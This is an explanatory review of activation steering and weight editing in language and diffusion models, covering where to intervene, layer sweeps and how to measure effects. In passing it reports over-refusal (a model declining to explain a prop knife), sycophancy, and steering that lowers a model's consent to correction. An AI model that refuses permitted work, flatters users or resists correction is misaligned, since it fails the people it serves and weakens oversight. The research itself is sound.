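# Where to intervene in a neural network, and why the choice of layer matters

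## What does it mean to intervene at one place in a network?

Neural networks that generate text or images process their input in a series of stages. After training, researchers can still change what such a network does. They can alter the numbers that pass through a stage while the network runs, which is usually called steering, or change some of the stage's weights, which is called editing. Either way, they have to choose where in the network to make the change. Most of the research is on language transformers and image diffusion models, and what counts as a place to intervene differs between the two.

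### Inside a language transformer

A language transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds in a small model and to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. "Block" and "layer" mean the same thing in a transformer, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta that turns up in much of this research, has 32 of them. A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

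h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is a token's vector after layer l, and h_0 is the vector it started with. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it. When the equation is unrolled, the final vector is the starting vector plus all the updates. Whatever a researcher adds at layer 5 is still in that sum at layer 30, unless some block in between adds something that cancels it.

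Each block has two modules. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to those weights. The heads of one layer work in parallel and their outputs simply sum, so it is possible to alter one head and leave its neighbors alone. The MLP, a small two-matrix network, works on each token separately: one matrix maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on that list, and a second matrix maps the result back. In the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the MLP works on the stream after attention has already added to it:

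block_l(h) = attn_l(h) + MLP_l(h + attn_l(h))

(This leaves out a normalization step before each module, and in the attention term h stands for the vectors of all tokens so far.) After the last block, an output matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

### Inside an image diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise, over and over. In training, the designers mix a real image x_0 with random noise ε,

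x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so that a large t means mostly noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, and each application is a denoising step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process out of pixel space. An autoencoder first compresses the image, the denoising happens on the compressed version, and a decoder restores the pixels at the end. With a typical autoencoder, a color picture of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position.

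For the denoising network Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net. It shrinks the image representation step by step down to a bottleneck and enlarges it again, and skip connections carry information straight across from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The text prompt enters through cross-attention, which computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

with the queries Q coming from the image positions and the keys K and values V from the encoded prompt. Each image position thus receives its own weighted mixture of information from the prompt. The number of the denoising step takes a different route: in Stable Diffusion, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, it enters as an addition inside the convolutional residual blocks. These details matter because a U-Net's blocks are not interchangeable. SDXL Turbo, a fast model that needs only one to four denoising steps, has 11 transformer blocks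 with cross-attention spread over the downward path, the bottleneck and the upward path, according to Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*.

A diffusion transformer is closer to a language model. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the compressed image into patches and treated each patch as a token, so a 32 × 32 grid with 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. A stack of blocks, 28 in their largest model, then processes the whole sequence at a constant resolution. Their models took a class label as input. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two later designs that accept text. PixArt-α adds cross-attention, while MMDiT lets image and text tokens attend to each other jointly, with separate weights for the two. U-Nets were the mainstream choice until about 2023, and diffusion transformers have since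 replaced them in the most advanced image models.

### Adding a vector, or changing the weights

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations during a run, while the weights stay as they are:

h_l′ = h_l + α·v_l

The coefficient α is the strength. Every block after layer l then computes from the changed state.

The most common recipe for v_l is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions about a behavior, for instance whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. They run each question twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behavior and once with the opposite letter, and record the residual stream at that letter. The two texts differ in a single token, so subtracting one state from the other cancels most of what they share.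 Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise that belongs to individual questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) still uses the same formula:

v_l = (1/N) · Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

where a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the activations at layer l for the two versions of pair i. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream had only three entries and that three pairs gave these states at layer 10:

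| Pair | With the behavior | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.5, 0.5) | (1.0, −0.5, 0.0) |
| 2 | (3.0, 0.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) | (2.0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 2.5, 1.0) | (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Mean | (2.5, 1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5, 0.0) |

The steering vector is v_10 = (1.5, −0.5, 0.0). Its third entry is zero because the differences in pairs 2 and 3 have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. If a new prompt produces the state (1.2, 2.0, 0.4), steering with α = 2 changes it to (4.2, 1.0, 0.4). Steering with α = −1 instead gives (−0.3, 2.5, 0.4), which moves the state away from the behavior.

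The same pairs would give a different vector at layer 11. So when a researcher moves the intervention from one layer to the next, both the vector and the place where it is applied usually change.

The strength of a push also has to be judged against the length of the state it modifies. In the example, the push 2·v_10 has length 3.16, which is more than the state's 2.37. The same push would be only about 5% of the length of a state of length 60. This matters in practice because the length of real residual-stream vectors varies considerably with depth and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore rescales the vector to length 1 and multiplies it by the length of the current activation, so that α = 0.3 means a push 30% as long as the activation at any layer. Other papers use the raw vector, or a unit vector with an absolute α, so α values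 from different papers may not be comparable.

The direction v_l can also be the weight vector of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a concept from activations. Another source is a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few mostly interpretable feature vectors. Researchers can add or subtract any of these vectors. Surkov and colleagues add one to the update of a single transformer block in SDXL Turbo. They set its strength separately at each image position, so they can limit the change to a marked part of the picture.

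A weight edit, by contrast, lasts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to rewrite single facts. ROME changes W, the second matrix of one MLP, and treats it as a lookup table in which an input vector k (the key) retrieves an output vector Wk (the value). Making the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle takes three steps.

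1. It feeds the model short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. This gives the key k_new.
2. It searches for an output vector v_new that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty if the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is start to drift.
3. It replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_new)ᵀ, where Λ = (v_new − Wk_new) / ((C⁻¹k_new)ᵀk_new) and C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

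Multiplying Ŵ by k_new gives v_new, as intended, because the added term equals v_new − Wk_new. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k_new)ᵀk. That number is zero for some keys and large for keys that resemble k_new, so by construction the edit also changes the outputs for some similar inputs. The formula minimizes the total disturbance to the associations already in the matrix. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose their layer. This method copies activations from an intact run into a damaged one to see which of them restore the answer. As a baseline, they used a cruder edit that fine-tunes the weights of a single layer on the new fact.

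### Sites and sweeps

A site is the place in a network where an intervention is made. Specifying a site requires the layer number and also the module (the whole residual stream, one attention head or the MLP), the token or image positions and, in a diffusion model, the denoising steps. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a complete specification: the residual stream at layer 40, at every token position during generation, with a unit-length vector taken from that layer. The experiment also includes a run with the steering strength α set to 0, to detect any difference caused by the software rather than by steering.

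Papers that intervene at the "same" layer can still differ in details that look minor, such as which token positions they change. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at all positions after the user's prompt, whereas Gadgil, Lin and Lee add theirs at the last token in *Where to Steer* (2026). A weight edit has no chosen token position, because the altered matrix processes every token, and its effect on each one depends on how well that token matches the new key. In a diffusion model, the same weights run at every denoising step, so a weight edit normally acts throughout, but a researcher can add a vector at just a few steps.

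Models also differ in how many layers they have, which makes raw layer numbers hard to compare. Relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, allows comparison across models. For example, layer 16 of 32 and layer 20 of 40 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

The standard way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, which repeats the same intervention at each candidate layer and measures the result. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at each layer in turn, with multipliers of −1 and 1, and scored the model on 50 held-out questions. The procedure is simple but requires many runs. Sweeping 32 layers with seven strengths and 50 questions takes 11,200 runs for a single behavior, and varying the module or the token position would add more.

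### Two measurements

Efficacy is how far an intervention produces the intended change. For a fact edit, it can be the share of edited facts that the model now returns. For steering, Gadgil and colleagues use a measure they call steerability. They apply seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, record the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one at each strength, and fit a line. The slope is the score, so a site scores well if raising α reliably shifts the model toward the desired answer.

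Collateral damage is any unintended change caused by an intervention. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the related term specificity for whether an intervention alters only its target. Their example is a model that refuses too much, such as one that will not explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering is effective if the model now helps with the knife. It is specific if the model still writes fluently, does arithmetic as before, refuses harmful requests, and keeps refusing them when the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each of these, Goyal and Daumé subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score.

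Neither efficacy nor damage is very informative alone. At α = 0 the intervention does no damage but also has no effect. With a large enough α, many interventions can force the target behavior but ruin the text, which is why Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of multipliers. Suppose that steering at site A raises a behavior from 40% to 80% of answers and lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by 15 points, while steering at site B raises it to 70% and lowers accuracy by one point. A is better on efficacy alone. But a higher α at B might reach 80% with a three-point loss of accuracy, or B might never reach 80%, so comparing the sites requires measuring both quantities over a range of α. Meng and colleagues report three scores for a fact edit: accuracy on the edited statement, on a paraphrase of it, and on an unrelated fact.

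Work on images needs its own measures. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defines it as 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are the vectors that the CLIP network assigns to the text and the picture. LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), measures how different two pictures look by comparing the activations they produce inside an image-recognition network. Surkov and colleagues plot the two against each other, with similarity to the edit's text on one axis and distance from the original picture on the other. This pairing is an imperfect measure of damage, because even a successful edit must move the picture some distance from the original.

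These measurements can show how much the site matters. Moving the same kind of intervention a few layers up or down, or from one module to another, might change its efficacy and damage only a little, or it might determine whether the intervention works at all. If the site matters a lot, the next question is whether anyone can predict a good one. Methods such as causal tracing, linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state to see which token it favors, might do this with far less computation than a sweep. They all give some evidence of where a network carries a piece of information, but that may not be the place to change it, so their predictions need to be compared with the results of a sweep.

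## How much does the layer or module change the effect of steering a language model?

Researchers often steer language models at their middle layers, in large part because of sweeps that Panickssery and colleagues ran on Llama 2 in 2023. They tested their difference-of-means method, contrastive activation addition, at every layer of two chat models for seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (consenting to correction or change). In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect was largest at and around layer 13 of 32, a relative depth of 0.41. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15 of 40, a relative depth of about 0.36. The effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviors.

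Even at a well-chosen layer, steering controlled some behaviors better than others. At layer 13 of the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector at the same layer slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

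Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the sweep for refusal alone and added the 70-billion model, which has 80 layers. The effect again peaked at about 0.4 of the depth. It also shrank as the models grew, and they fitted a curve to the peak effect y,

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. But a curve with three free constants can fit three models closely whatever the underlying pattern, so it is weak evidence for a scaling law. The evidence for 0.4 is also narrower than it looks, since it comes from one model family and mostly from multiple-choice questions.

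Researchers still choose middle layers, sometimes for other reasons. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used layer 40 because it was in the middle of the range of layers where a linear probe was most accurate, and because the half of the network after it could still act on the change.

### Other models, other tasks

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check across model families, with tests on up to 36 models from 14 families. It did not test contrastive activation addition. Two of the methods it tested try to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without the usual worked examples in the prompt. A task vector is the residual-stream state that a prompt with examples produces at some layer. The researcher uses it to replace the state at the same layer of a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average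 outputs of the attention heads that do most to restore the right answer, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream.

Da Silva and colleagues applied each vector at every layer in turn and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when it saw five examples. The percentages are shares of all model-task combinations:

| Method | Reached half of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% of it |
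|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, strength and number of heads also searched | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

Each combination was scored at its best layer, so the failures are cases where no layer worked well. Where steering worked, the best layer for function vectors varied widely between models and between tasks. Task vectors often scored high at their best layer but low on average across all layers, so a badly chosen layer could lose most of the effect. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, including the number of layers, heads and dimensions, and found no clear pattern. For function vectors, they also chose the best of many settings using the same 50 items they tested on, so the real success rates may be lower.

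More recent layer choices are just as scattered. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, steered four models toward 26 instructions, 12 about format and 14 about the language of the answer. They took the layers from an earlier study by Stolfo and colleagues, who had found them to work best for their own steering method. Here are four of the instructions, with relative depth in brackets:

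| Instruction | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write in capital letters | 27 (0.84) | 12 (0.46) | 29 (0.91) | 27 (0.64) |
| Use a given number of bullet points | 16 (0.50) | 16 (0.62) | 16 (0.50) | 9 (0.21) |
| Highlight a given number of sections | 21 (0.66) | 13 (0.50) | 25 (0.78) | 39 (0.93) |
| Include a title | 16 (0.50) | 13 (0.50) | 16 (0.50) | 21 (0.50) |

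Within Gemma-2-9B, the chosen layers range from 9 to 39, out of 42. An instruction may work best at a late layer in one model and a middle layer in another, even when the models are similar in size. The most common choice in all four models is exactly the midpoint, which accounts for 15 of the 26 instructions in Gemma-2-9B. The midpoint may really be best that often, or it may be a default for cases where no layer stood out. A list of the best layers also doesn't show how much worse the others were. If layer 20 would have done nearly as well as layer 39, the spread matters little in practice.

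The choice of layer varies less for personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 of 32 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, they used layer 20 of 28 for evil and sycophancy, and layer 16 for hallucination. These layers also came from earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the layers fixed and changed the method, so their results also show how much the kind of intervention matters. Without steering or an instruction in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B met 11.4% of the format requirements. A constant vector, trained to make the desired responses more likely, raised this to 13.4%. A variant that computes a separate strength for each token, trained on the same objective and applied at the same layers, reached 66.1%. Both methods used a strength setting of 1, so some of the gap may be because the constant vector was too weak. But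 someone who had tried only the constant vector might have concluded that these were bad layers to steer.

### A learned intervention that works early and late

One recent method does not follow the middle-layer pattern at all. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the fixed vector with a small trained network called FLAS, for flow-based activation steering. It takes the activations h at one layer and a written description c of the desired concept, and moves the activations in N small steps:

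h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v_θ(h_k, kT/N, c)

The trained function v_θ gives a direction that depends on the current activations, the step and the concept, and T controls the total strength. If v_θ always returned the same vector, the formula would reduce to ordinary steering with α = T. Jin and colleagues use three steps and train a single network for v_θ on about 16,000 concepts.

AxBench tests how well a model can work a given concept into its answers. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. On concepts absent from training, the steering method FLAS scored 1.015 at its default layer, layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's 26. It scored 1.044 at layer 10, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. At layer 15, the closest of the three to the middle of the model,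 it scored 0.946, which was significantly worse than at layer 20 but still better than plain prompting, which scored 0.762.

I would not conclude much from the dip at layer 15, because the significance test accounts for variation between concepts but not between training runs.

Layer 15 scored 0.069 lower than layer 20, while cutting the number of steps from three to one lowered the score by 0.178. Going from three steps to four lowered it by 0.034, and going to five restored almost all of that, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the score by a few hundredths. The ablation tested only three layers, so it supports only the limited conclusion that this method can work about equally well at relative depths of 0.38 and 0.77.

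FLAS may depend less on the choice of layer than a difference of means does. A difference of means captures whatever separates two sets of texts at one layer, whether or not the later layers use it. Jin and colleagues train FLAS on the text that the model writes, so the training signal passes back through all the later layers, and FLAS can learn whatever change at its own layer leads to the right output. It can also adapt the change to the prompt and the token, and it learns how large the change must be at that layer, whereas a researcher has to set the size of a constant vector by hand.

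It is unclear which of these matters most. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte list an AxBench score of 0.322 for a difference of means. A constant vector that they trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt scored 0.903, and a version with a separate strength for each token scored 0.900. The whole gain came from training, and making the strength depend on the input added nothing, but this result covers only one layer. A direct test would compare a difference of means, a trained constant vector and an input-dependent network across the same layers of the same model.

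Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to steer at all of them. Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores in Llama-3.2-3B at the level of coherence that prompting produces. Constant vectors trained jointly for every layer scored 95.8 out of 100, while steering at a single layer scored 57.4. This does not work for every method. In the AxBench results that Jin and colleagues collected, Activation Transport, which applies a learned affine map to the activations, scored slightly higher at all layers than at layer 20 in Gemma-2-2B (0.187 against 0.144), but lower in Gemma-2-9B (0.161 against 0.270).

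### What makes a sweep fair

A sweep is supposed to isolate the effect of the layer, but several other things can change along with it.

First, the same vector may not suit every layer. A direction that represents refusal at layer 13 may mean something else at layer 25, so a sweep that reuses one vector can understate the effect of steering at layers far from where the vector was extracted. Panickssery and colleagues extracted a new vector at each layer for their main sweep. In a separate experiment, they applied the layer-13 vector at other layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. It still worked at many of them, and even better at some earlier layers, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. The larger effect at earlier layers may arise because activations there are usually shorter, so a vector of fixed length changes them more in relative terms. The gradual growth in activation length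 across layers would not by itself explain the steep fall.

Strength can reverse a ranking outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have length 20 at layer 10 and length 80 at layer 20, that the steering vectors have length 1, and that the unsteered model shows the behavior in 40% of its answers. Steering gives these results:

| Push as a share of activation length | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
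|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% (α = 2) | 52% (α = 8) |
| 20% | 54% (α = 4) | 66% (α = 16) |
| 40% | 62% (α = 8) | 78% (α = 32) |

At equal relative strength, layer 20 scores higher than layer 10 in every row. A researcher who fixed α = 8 for both layers would instead pick layer 10, because it scores 62% at that setting and layer 20 scores 52%.

This problem may affect the Llama 2 sweeps. Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer with one constant multiplier, without equalizing the vectors' lengths across layers, and then tried other multipliers only at that layer. They acknowledge that this could have skewed the ranking. Their vectors were not all of length 1, though, and if they also grew with depth, the distortion was probably smaller than in the example.

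Equal relative strength is only a starting point, because a 20% push may leave the text intact at one layer and ruin it at another. It is better to find the strength at each layer that does the same amount of damage, then compare the layers at those strengths. Heyman and Vandeputte compare steering methods this way. They repeatedly halve a range of α from 0 to 10 until the steered answers reach a target coherence, then estimate the trait score at that point. With up to ten halvings per layer, applying this procedure to every layer of a 32-layer model would take up to 320 evaluations, compared with 32 for a sweep at one strength.

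Researchers should not choose a layer and report its effect using the same data. Suppose all 32 layers had a true success rate of 50% and a researcher tested each on a different set of 50 questions. The best layer would score about 65% on average, through luck alone. Using the same questions at every layer reduces this inflation but does not generally remove it. Panickssery and colleagues used the same 50 held-out questions per behavior to compare layers and to report the effect. Their middle-layer peak is unlikely to be due to chance, since the results are similar at neighboring layers and across behaviors, but the size of the effect at the peak may be somewhat inflated.

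*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a better procedure, choosing the layer and strength together on separate calibration data. This selected block 7 with a strength of 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, and block 8 with a strength of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both blocks are at a relative depth of 0.25, well before the usual middle layers. The vectors were function vectors, built from attention heads in later layers than the ones where they worked best. The best layer to take a vector from can therefore differ from the best layer to add it to.

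### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the residual stream as the most common place in a block to add a steering vector. The alternatives are the outputs of attention, individual attention heads and the MLP.

For constant vectors these options overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose a researcher adds a vector u_h to the output of each selected head h in layer l. An output matrix O_h translates each head's result into the residual stream, so the attention module's output becomes

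attn_l′ = attn_l + α · Σ O_h u_h

The sum is one fixed vector, so adding it to the residual stream just after attention would have the same effect. Likewise, in the block layout given earlier, adding a vector to the MLP's output is the same as adding it to the stream as it leaves the block. Comparing heads, MLPs and the residual stream therefore largely means comparing different vectors, because researchers extract a different vector from each. Steering through heads restricts the change to directions that the chosen heads can write, and often spreads the change over several layers.

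The classic example of steering through attention heads is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Li, Patel and colleagues made LLaMA-7B more truthful. They trained a linear probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads to distinguish true from false answers. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate. The researchers then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each head's activations along a chosen direction in proportion to their usual spread along it.

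Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting attention heads was necessary, tuning the steering strength separately for each alternative. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing to comment. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, compared with 42.3% when they steered the selected heads and 35.4% when they steered all heads. A third method, steering selected individual coordinates across all the heads, scored 39.2%. It produced the most truthful answers of the three, 55.3% against 45.1% for selected heads, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text about seven times as much. This is good evidence that steering a subset of heads works better than steering all of them. Li and colleagues did not run the same test on the MLPs or the residual stream.

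The number of heads required to build an effective function vector also varies between models. When the task was naming capitals, Da Silva and colleagues found that a vector built from two heads was nearly enough in GPT-J 6B. In Mistral-7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model.

Few studies compare modules under controlled conditions, even in 2025 and 2026. The most direct comparison is in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which tests attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream as places to reduce sycophancy. Steering the MLP or the residual stream sometimes made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but steering more strongly did not reliably increase the effect, and the text often deteriorated. Steering several MLP layers at once could make the model repeat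 itself or produce nonsense. Steering attention heads gave more targeted and stable control. These results favor heads, at least for sycophancy, but the vector and the size of the disturbance changed along with the module, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the module alone.

Steering a single dimension may sometimes work better than steering a whole head. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) took heads and MLPs that existing methods had selected and steered them one dimension at a time. In one head in layer 27, some single dimensions gave better results than all 128 together, apparently because a head mixes helpful and harmful dimensions. The paper tested every fourth dimension, or 32 per head. The best of 32 may score well partly by chance, so a gain of this kind needs confirmation on fresh data.

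*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) steers the outputs of 22 heads in one experiment and the residual stream after layer 41 in another, but doesn't compare the two sites. The experiments scale the vector differently, and only one keeps separate prompts for evaluation, so their effect sizes are weak evidence about which site is better.

The cleanest test, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), compares only two positions in a model's final block. It uses steering vectors trained separately for each position to improve mathematical reasoning, so neither position is tested with a direction made for somewhere else. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector changed the residual stream before the final block, and the other changed it after that block's attention, just before its MLP. Both gave a mean accuracy of about 38.8%. In a second model, both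 gave about 19.9%. At the very end of these networks, it made no measurable difference whether attention could respond to the change. The result could well be different in a middle block, where many later layers can still use what attention moves between tokens.

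## Why does the same change act differently at different depths?

Adding a vector to the residual stream can affect the output in two ways. The vector stays in the running sum, so the output matrix eventually acts on it. Every later block also takes the changed state as input and may compute a different update. An early change therefore passes through many blocks that can amplify it, convert it into something else or cancel it, while a change after the last block affects the output only through the output matrix.

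### A linear approximation

For small pushes, a formula captures this. Let F stand for all the blocks after layer l, so that the final state is h_L = F(h_l). Adding α·v to h_l changes the final state by about α·J·v. Here J is the Jacobian of F, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit change in the j-th number of h_l. Multiplying by the output matrix W_U gives the change in the token scores:

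Δscores ≈ α · W_U · J · v

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation. The version here follows a single token and leaves out the normalization just before the output matrix.

Because each block adds its update to the stream, J is a product with one factor for each later block:

J = (I + B_L) · … · (I + B_(l+1))

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and B_k is the Jacobian of block k's update. If only two blocks remain, numbered 1 and 2, multiplying out gives I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2·B_1. The I term is the push itself, which arrives unchanged. B_1 and B_2 are the two blocks' responses to the push, and B_2·B_1 is block 2's response to block 1's response. Each additional block doubles the number of terms, so a push with 22 blocks ahead of it has about four million. A push after the last block has only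 the I term, so its effect is α·W_U·v.

Many directions have almost no effect on the token scores a researcher tracks. For q scores on each of k prompts, in a stream with d dimensions, d − qk independent directions change none of the scores to first order, according to *Activation Flow* (2026). With two scores on each of 20 prompts and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,056 such directions. These directions depend on J, so a vector that works at one layer may do nothing at another.

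J also depends on the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues built a two-layer model with four possible inputs. Steering works best at layer 1 for two of the inputs and at layer 2 for the other two. Steering at the wrong layer moves the model away from the desired behavior.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the score of the desired token is the second one, so the readout is u = (0, 1). One block remains, and it adds A·h to the state h, with

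A = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

This block multiplies the first number by 3 and adds the result to the second. A push of v = (1, 0) before the block becomes (1, 0) + (0, 3) = (1, 3), which raises the score by 3. The same push after the block stays (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged, because the readout uses only the second number and no later block remains to carry the push into it.

Now suppose the block erases instead:

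A = [[0, 0], [0, −0.9]]

The block removes 90% of the second number. A push of (0, 1) before the block shrinks to (0, 0.1) and raises the score by 0.1, while the same push after the block raises it by 1. Two such blocks in a row would shrink the push to (0, 0.01).

The best direction for a push can also change with depth. The effect of a push made before the converting block is the push's dot product with uᵀ(I + A) = (3, 1), so the most effective push of a given length points along (3, 1). After the block, the most effective push points along (0, 1).

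### Where the approximation fails

J gives the slope at the unsteered state, so the estimate gets worse as the push grows. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the neglected terms grow with the square of the push, so doubling a small push roughly quadruples the error. *Activation Flow* instead moves the state along a curve and recomputes J at every point.

Under stronger assumptions, the effect of steering can stay linear at larger strengths. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that a model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, and derives from this that steering changes a concept's log-odds in direct proportion to the steering strength.

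Normalization, however, limits what a push can do. Suppose the final state is (4, 3) and the network divides it by its length, 5, before the readout. The score is then 0.6, and its slope in the direction (0, 1) is 0.128:

| α | Score from the linear approximation | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 13.40 | 1.00 |

The actual score can never exceed 1, however hard one pushes.

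Something similar happens in a whole transformer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* writes the steered scores as

scores(α) = LN(h_l + α·v + R(α)) · W_Uᵀ

where LN is the final normalization and R(α) collects everything that the later blocks add. (This formula treats states as rows, so the output matrix comes last.) Each block normalizes its own input, so R(α) stays bounded while α·v keeps growing. For very large α, the scores depend only on v and no longer on the prompt.

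In that limit, a push at any layer acts like a push after the last block, because the blocks' responses are negligible in comparison. The choice of layer then matters only because it determines which vector the researcher uses. In the paper's experiments at α = 200, steering at middle and late layers favored tokens more closely tied to the target concept than steering at early layers did.

At more moderate strengths, depth can change how the response varies with steering strength. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments by Wu and colleagues in which steering later layers harder made the target concept steadily more present, while at earlier layers its presence rose and then fell. A change at an earlier layer passes through more nonlinear blocks, so the linear approximation may fail at a lower strength, but this explanation is a conjecture.

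### Later blocks can compute with an early change

The converting block in the toy example has a real counterpart in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. Shih, Winnicki and Darve fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at layer 12, at the token that states it, without changing the text.

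If later blocks compute with the flipped bit, the next state should follow from both that bit and the next move. It did in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, so the edit had altered an intermediate value and not just favored a particular answer.

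In the first version of the task, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next state, removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. This is direct causal evidence that a later block converts an earlier change. It also suggests that the same edit would do little after layer 22, because attention has already copied the old value. In the second version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, so there may be no sharp cutoff. A similar cutoff could also explain why the layer-13 vector in Llama 2 lost most of its effect when researchers applied it after about layer 17, but that experiment did not identify the cause.

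Ordinary steering vectors may work differently. Shih and colleagues added a function vector at its usual early block, then subtracted the same vector at a later one. The vector's effect should have survived if the blocks in between had turned it into something that no longer depended on the vector. But the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited to subtract the vector until about blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, where other vectors of the same length also began to change the answer. In these tests, steering worked only if the added vector stayed in the stream through most of the network.

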